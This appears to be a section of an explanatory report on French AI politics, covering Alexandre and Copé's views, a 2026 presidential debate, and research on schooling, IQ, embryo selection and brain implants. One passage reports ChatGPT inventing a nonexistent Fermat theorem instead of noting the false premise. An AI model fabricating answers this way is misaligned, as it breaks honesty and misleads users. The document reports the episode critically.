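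Other French politicians think strict rules can help industry. The deputy Isabelle Rauch told the Assemblée nationale that France could win the contest if it used demanding standards to become more competitive. This could work if customers prefer AI they can trust, but the large American spending commitments suggest that companies can grow very fast without European standards. Copé wants politics to regulate, but that does not show how much he would let a rule cost European companies, so he may be closer to Rauch or to Alexandre.

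### Who should govern?

Alexandre wants leaders who understand technology. He was appalled that Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, boasted of not having a smartphone. Europe, he said, would not have an adequate model of government until it appointed "a geek at its head". He told Bloëdt this was unlikely because people who understand AI can earn millions in the private sector and have little reason to sit in the European Parliament. The obvious remedy is to pay politicians more, but he believes voters want to pay them less. He expected no help from existing parties either, because the right feared what AI and biology would do to procreation, and the left disliked an economy that produced billionaires and threatened the trade unions.

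He undermined this diagnosis when asked whether the American elite was more aware of technology. He said it was not, but that it had less influence on the course of technology than Europe's elite. If American politicians understand technology no better than European ones and America still leads, politicians' ignorance cannot be the main reason Europe lags. His answer suggests that America leads because its politicians interfere less, which is an odd conclusion for someone who wants a new political elite to save democracy.

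Politicians have begun to make similar accusations against their own profession. An editorial in *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), published by former prime minister Édouard Philippe's party, Horizons, quotes the writer Giuliano da Empoli, who compares Western leaders facing the technology companies to the Aztecs facing the conquistadors. He says the leaders submitted, hoping that some of the magic would rub off on them. Da Empoli accuses them of deference, whereas Alexandre accuses them mainly of ignorance. Electing more engineers to parliament would not make it less deferential, and might make it more so if they hoped to return to the companies afterwards.

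Ministers can also rely on experts, as they do in medicine or defence. At a debate between the main parties in Marseille in September 2026, the Socialist leader Olivier Faure proposed international scientific expertise on AI, like that which exists for the climate, according to Regards' *IA*. This would be quicker than replacing a political class, and it fits Copé's thesis better than Alexandre's.

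Copé and Alexandre both want a stronger state. Alexandre says it must also be better informed, and Copé's demand for precise measures at least implies this. They differ on who should be in charge, since Alexandre says good regulation requires a new elite, while Copé, in the publisher's account, sets no such condition.

### The presidential debate of December 2026

Alexandre's themes have since entered ordinary French politics. On 4 December 2026, five presidential candidates debated AI at the Adopt AI summit in Paris, 134 days before the first round (RTL, *Débat sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026). All five backed "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that France or Europe can build and run without depending on foreign companies. They disagreed about taxing AI and European digital rules (Loupia, *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*, 2026).

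Business AM gives the fullest account of their positions:

- Marine Le Pen wanted to put France first and not wait for slow agreement within the EU. She proposed a sovereign fund financed by private savings, and public contracts for French companies.
- Bruno Retailleau also argued for a France-first approach. He and Le Pen both wanted lighter regulation and exemptions from the GDPR and the AI Act.
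- Gabriel Attal proposed €200 billion of public and private money over ten years, and defended the European single market.
- Raphaël Glucksmann wanted a European fund, and suggested using profits from automation to pay for social protection.
- Édouard Philippe favoured practical partnerships between European states, and simpler rules that kept the essential protections.

Attal and Glucksmann warned that without a European single market France could become a digital colony, a phrase Alexandre had used in 2018. Alexandre is close to them on the role of Europe, since he calls for a single data market. On rules he is closer to Retailleau and Le Pen, though his rejection of protectionism is hard to reconcile with Le Pen's plan to favour French companies. The candidates agree on sovereignty, but some rely on European scale to achieve it and others on national freedom of action.

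Retailleau, who leads Copé's party, Les Républicains, had set out his programme in July. In *Sur l'IA, nous avons une fenêtre de tir de deux ans*, Retailleau (2026) proposed a minister for AI attached to the prime minister, a secure sovereign cloud for sensitive data, and sovereign data centres with 1 gigawatt of capacity in 2030 and 4 gigawatts in 2035. He put the cost at about €25 billion over five years, partly offset by savings in the civil service. He also said that four American companies had invested $600 billion the year before. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%* implies about $410 billion for 2025, so his figure looks too high, though the gap with France is very large either way.

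In July Retailleau accepted that France would need Europe for the most advanced models, softening the France-first position he took in December. The programme belongs to the party, and Copé is not known to have endorsed it.

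## Intelligence, education and human enhancement

Alexandre has written most about what happens to people whose minds cannot compete with AI, a problem France would face even if it built its own. He thinks schools make the problem worse, and in his books he considers a more drastic answer, raising human intelligence by genetic or electronic means. In his half of the 2019 book, Copé lists the same techniques as matters for politics to decide.

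### Alexandre's chain of reasoning

Alexandre holds that AI favours people with strong conceptual intelligence, roughly the ability to reason with abstract ideas, while schools steer children towards endangered jobs. He thinks the resulting inequality feeds populism. In his 2019 article he also denies that education in its current form could prevent this. He writes that politicians pretend schools and training can bring the population up to AI's level, but that education "has never demonstrated its ability of increasing intellectual capacities".

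His interview with Miailhe, which he gave in 2017, supplies the economics. AI will be cheap and human intelligence is expensive, so the least talented people risk being left behind. Alexandre said that democracy would not survive if current gaps in IQ persisted. (IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.)

The claim that AI rewards intelligence is open to doubt, because an ability usually loses value when a cheap substitute appears. In June 2023 Alexandre spoke at a Paris conference of politicians from the Rassemblement National, Marine Le Pen's party. According to the Patriots for Europe Foundation's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe*, he said that GPT-4 had a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.989% of French people, and that only 20,000 of them could beat it, though his percentage implies about 7,500. If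 AI reasons better than almost everyone, it threatens engineers as well as cleaners. Alexandre answers that able people will work with AI instead of competing against it. He may be right, but then skill with AI tools matters as much as IQ.

### What he recommends and what he predicts

Alexandre's clearest recommendation in the 2019 article is to reduce intellectual inequalities by spending as much on research into teaching methods as on the fight against cancer, though he names no sum. In the 2023 edition of *La Guerre des intelligences*, reviewed by Agence Europe, he complains that classrooms have hardly changed in a century while operating theatres have changed completely. He wants schools to experiment with teaching that adapts to each child, and thinks levelling out cognitive inequalities should be "the obsession of the State".

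It is harder to tell where the two men stand on human enhancement, meaning the use of genetic, medical or electronic means to raise healthy people's abilities. The summary of the 2017 edition contains only questions about whether humanity should upgrade itself biologically, merge with AI, or ban or strictly limit AI. In the Miailhe interview, Alexandre called education and training the best way to reduce intellectual inequality, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2019. He added that they would not be enough and predicted that people would use technology to enhance their minds, saying he was "convinced" of it.

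The 2023 edition comes closer to recommending enhancement. It presents brain implants and genetic selection as ways to create an "ultra-egalitarian society", though Alexandre admits that both raise ethical problems. Olivier Jehin, the reviewer, thinks Alexandre prefers genetic selection, "at least for the moment". But in the published text of his June 2023 talk, Alexandre says that implants and "intellectual eugenics" are not a viable solution for humanity's future. Earlier in the same talk, he says that brain implants would be justified if superintelligence arrived. He has clearly recommended better teaching and predicted enhancement, but his statements about whether he wants it conflict.

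### Does schooling raise intelligence?

People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, but this could be because more intelligent children stay at school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, looked for studies that could separate the two explanations. They combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, and found gains in all three types of study:

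| Who the studies compared | Gain per extra year (IQ points) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with different amounts of education, allowing for their scores when young | 1.2 | Early tests are imprecise, so some of the original difference remains |
| People born before and after a reform that lengthened schooling | 2.1 | The result mainly concerns people who would have left school early |
| Children of similar ages whom the entry date put in different school years | 5.2 | No study checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood |

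A Norwegian reform in the 1960s shows how the second type works. It added two years of compulsory schooling, but municipalities introduced it at different times. Researchers could therefore compare the army intelligence test scores of young men from different places, and they estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling.

Alexandre's claim that education has never been shown to raise intellectual capacity was therefore wrong when he published it, a year after this analysis. The effects also last into old age. In the reform studies they were as large at about 70 as at 18, and in the first type of study they shrank with age but were still detectable in people over 80.

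The analysis does not fully refute his position. Most of the studies used tests of specific abilities, such as memory or reasoning, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether schooling raises general intelligence or a set of narrower skills. They also did not know whether the gains from successive years add up, or whether weak pupils gain more than strong ones.

Later research has reduced one of the estimates, the gain from a year of higher education, from about 1 point to 0.4. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) reached the lower figure in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* by reanalysing data on Britons born in 1970 and correcting for errors in the tests. Their correction does not affect the reform studies, which don't rely on a childhood test. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (2025) used a natural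 experiment involving thousands of people and found no lasting physical change in the brain. Schooling can still improve how people think without leaving a difference visible on a scan.

In *Schooling and adult cognitive skills*, Cappellari, Checchi and Ovidi (2026) used school reforms in 21 European countries to estimate the effect of an extra year of schooling. It raised adults' numeracy and literacy by 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, which would be 3 to 4 points on an IQ scale, although the tests used were not IQ tests. The gains were larger for people from middle-class and wealthy backgrounds. This supports a weaker version of Alexandre's claim, that schooling raises ability but more of it may not close the gaps between people. Cappellari and colleagues also think education helps partly by leading to demanding jobs, which keep skills in use. If AI takes over many of those jobs, some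 of the benefit could disappear.

### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, and a laboratory can test a few cells from each embryo before the parents choose one. For a disease caused by a single gene, the test can be decisive. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, so companies add them up into a "polygenic score", giving more weight to variants with a stronger link to the trait.

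Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated what parents would gain by implanting the embryo with the highest score for IQ. On their model's assumptions, the calculation for ten embryos goes like this:

1. Their score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Its correlation with IQ is the square root of 0.043, or about 0.21.
2. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so predictions for unrelated people have a standard deviation of 0.21 × 15, or about 3.1 points.
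3. Embryos from one couple have half that variance. Dividing 3.1 by the square root of 2 gives about 2.2 points.
4. The highest of ten random values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 2.2 is about 3.4 points.

In simulations of embryos based on real people's genomes, the median gain was slightly lower, at 3.0 points. That is about the same as the gain from a year and a half of school in the reform studies. A typical round of IVF produces five usable embryos, which cuts the gain to about 2.5 points. Producing far more embryos would help little, since 1,000 would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten. A score that explained four times as much of the variation would help more, doubling the gain to about 6 points.

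These are averages, and an individual child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues considered an optimistic case where a much better score gave an expected IQ of 106. The child's IQ could still fall between 88 and 125, with a one-in-four chance of being below average. The researchers add in Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* that the scores work less well when comparing siblings and in people of non-European descent. Choosing for a higher IQ could also raise the risk of anorexia or autism, because some of the same variants are involved.

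Companies now sell such predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes two American firms. Nucleus predicts traits including IQ, height and eye colour, while Herasight offers an IQ predictor that is supposed to add 6 to 9 points. Herasight accuses Nucleus of misleading and unreliable predictions. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical post on the geneticist's blog The Infinitesimal, estimates that selecting from ten embryos would add 6 points, the bottom of Herasight's range. This estimate is an upper limit because it deliberately assumes a better predictor than the published ones.

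Other critics doubt that anyone should sell the tests yet. Researchers writing in the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* call the predictions "extremely uncertain" and expect a gain of perhaps a few IQ points. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects that intelligence has no definitive set of genetic markers. Live Science (2026) reports that the tests have no agreed standard of accuracy and that there are few consequences for misleading advertisements. WYSU (2026) reported in May that American professional bodies for medical genetics and reproductive medicine still considered polygenic risk scores too unreliable.

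Even if the companies are right, embryo selection would not produce Alexandre's egalitarian society. Parents choose among their own embryos, so if every couple used it, every family's average would rise by a similar amount and the gaps between families would remain. If only wealthy couples used it, the gaps would widen. Any effect on the electorate would also be slow, since a child from an embryo chosen today could not vote until about 2045.

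### Linking brains to computers

A brain–computer interface picks up electrical signals from nerve cells and turns them into commands for a machine. Some also send signals back to the brain. Alexandre told Miailhe that these devices would speed up AI's impact more than anything else over the next 20 years. He said Elon Musk's company Neuralink planned to insert the devices through veins in the neck, boost the neurons and connect them to databases.

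Neuralink's surgeons do in fact open the skull. The first patient, a paralysed man who received the implant in January 2024, used it to move a cursor on a screen. Restoring a lost ability falls far short of raising a healthy person's intelligence, though Alexandre's 20-year timeline still has about a decade left.

Alexandre had a second reason to expect such implants, apart from inequality. Some people propose that AI should do the technical work while humans specialise in care and kindness. The economist David Ricardo's theory of trade seems to support this, because everyone gains when each side does what it does relatively best. Alexandre thinks the plan would be suicidal, because AI may not always share human values and people who had given up technical work could not defend themselves against it. This argument is stronger than the one about equality, but it shows only that some humans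 must go on understanding AI, which they could do without implants.

### Copé and the law

The publisher's summary of Alexandre and Copé gives Copé's view that politics must decide on genetic manipulation, embryo selection and brain–computer interfaces, but not whether he would ban, limit or permit them.

French politicians did decide what may be done with embryos. The government was preparing to revise the country's bioethics law when the book came out. The National Assembly passed the final version on 29 June 2021, and it became law on 2 August. It opened IVF to single women and female couples, and allowed women to freeze their eggs without a medical reason. But it still limits genetic testing of embryos to couples who are likely to pass on a particularly serious and incurable disease. Choosing an embryo for its predicted IQ is therefore illegal in France. Scientists may edit the genes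 of embryos for research, but nobody may implant those embryos.

The law also restricts the recording of brain activity to medicine, research and certain expert evidence in court. The government can ban devices that alter brain activity if it suspects a serious danger to health.

This supports Copé's view that a parliament can set limits on such techniques, and the French parliament did so before companies were widely selling IQ predictions. But the limits apply only in France, and a French couple with enough money can travel to the United States, where embryo screening is legal. Alexandre expects that kind of pressure to overcome legal limits. In one of his scenarios in the 2023 edition, rival countries and groups race to enhance their populations because they fear falling behind.

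### Two objections to Alexandre

Jean-François Lambert, who taught neuroscience in Paris, and Rémi Sentis, who has written on applied mathematics, dispute the premise that AI will escape human control and replace human intelligence. According to their publisher, they accept that AI keeps getting more powerful. They argue that people who predict its independence overlook both the many ways people control technology and what is distinctive about human creativity. They also accuse transhumanists of taking shortcuts in their reasoning.

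The critics' point about control counts against Alexandre's case for implants as a defence against hostile machines. It does not refute his fear for democracy, because he worries mostly about the people and companies that control AI. His comments to Miailhe suggest a partial answer, which is that humanity's "life insurance" is to unite around common values and refuse to entrust everything to "silicon brains". He and his critics both want humans to stay in charge, but he doubts that present forms of control will last.

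The philosopher Olivier Rey debated Alexandre at the June 2023 conference and objected to his views on schools, but not to enhancement. Rey accepts that a country without AI will be dominated by others, as China was in the 19th century. But he also sees a danger within the country, because people lose abilities they no longer use. He therefore thinks children should grow up away from AI and develop their own powers of attention first. He says technology enriches the intellectually rich and impoverishes the intellectually poor, which is close to Alexandre's worry.

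Rey gave the example of asking ChatGPT for Fermat's "middle theorem", which does not exist. The chatbot invented a theorem stating that a prime number always lies between two consecutive whole numbers, although no whole number can. Someone who had learned arithmetic would notice the error, and Rey argued that pupils need such knowledge before they can judge a machine's answers.

Alexandre replied that Rey had misunderstood his statement that children should spend at least an hour a day on GPT-4. He said he wanted children to have a broad general education as well as a good command of AI. He argued that narrow specialists would not survive, because technical knowledge now lasts less than five years on average. He also dismissed Rey's example of technology-free schools in Silicon Valley as a small minority that people exaggerate.

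Their main remaining disagreement is about when children should start using AI. Rey pointed to Sweden's retreat from digital schooling and to the strong Chinese and Vietnamese candidates he had examined for the École polytechnique, France's leading engineering school. Neither example isolates the effect of technology, and Alexandre offered no evidence that an hour a day would help.

### Universities and AI lessons

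Alexandre has since turned against higher education. In his interview with 21News about *Ne faites plus d'études* (Stop studying), which he wrote with the essayist Olivier Babeau, he says that universities have admitted young people who were not intelligent or brave enough to be there. "Today's world is not made for the lazy", he says. He recommends teaching oneself, taking very short courses and mastering AI tools, and says that if he were 18, he would start a company immediately.

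Research on the value of a degree is mixed. Eriksson and colleagues found only a small effect on IQ, while Cappellari and colleagues found that completing college raised adult skills about twice as much as an average extra year of education. Both studied people who graduated long before ChatGPT, so neither can settle whether a degree will keep its value.

The advice also does little for the people Alexandre set out to help. In 2017 he said that an economy with almost free AI had room for people who are flexible, enterprising and creative, "and not everyone is". A confident 18-year-old with some family money may do well by skipping university and founding a company, but someone who needs a teacher and a timetable probably won't. If many people followed his advice, it could increase the inequality he blames for populism.

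On 19 June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a weekly hour of AI teaching for pupils in *seconde*, the first year of the lycée, when most are 15. The lessons will be part of their existing course in digital science and technology from autumn 2027, according to RTL's *"Donner les clés" pour comprendre* (2026). This is less than the hour a day Alexandre wanted, while Rey wanted children kept away from AI for as long as possible. The lessons are due to begin a few months after the presidential election, so the next government could still change the plan.
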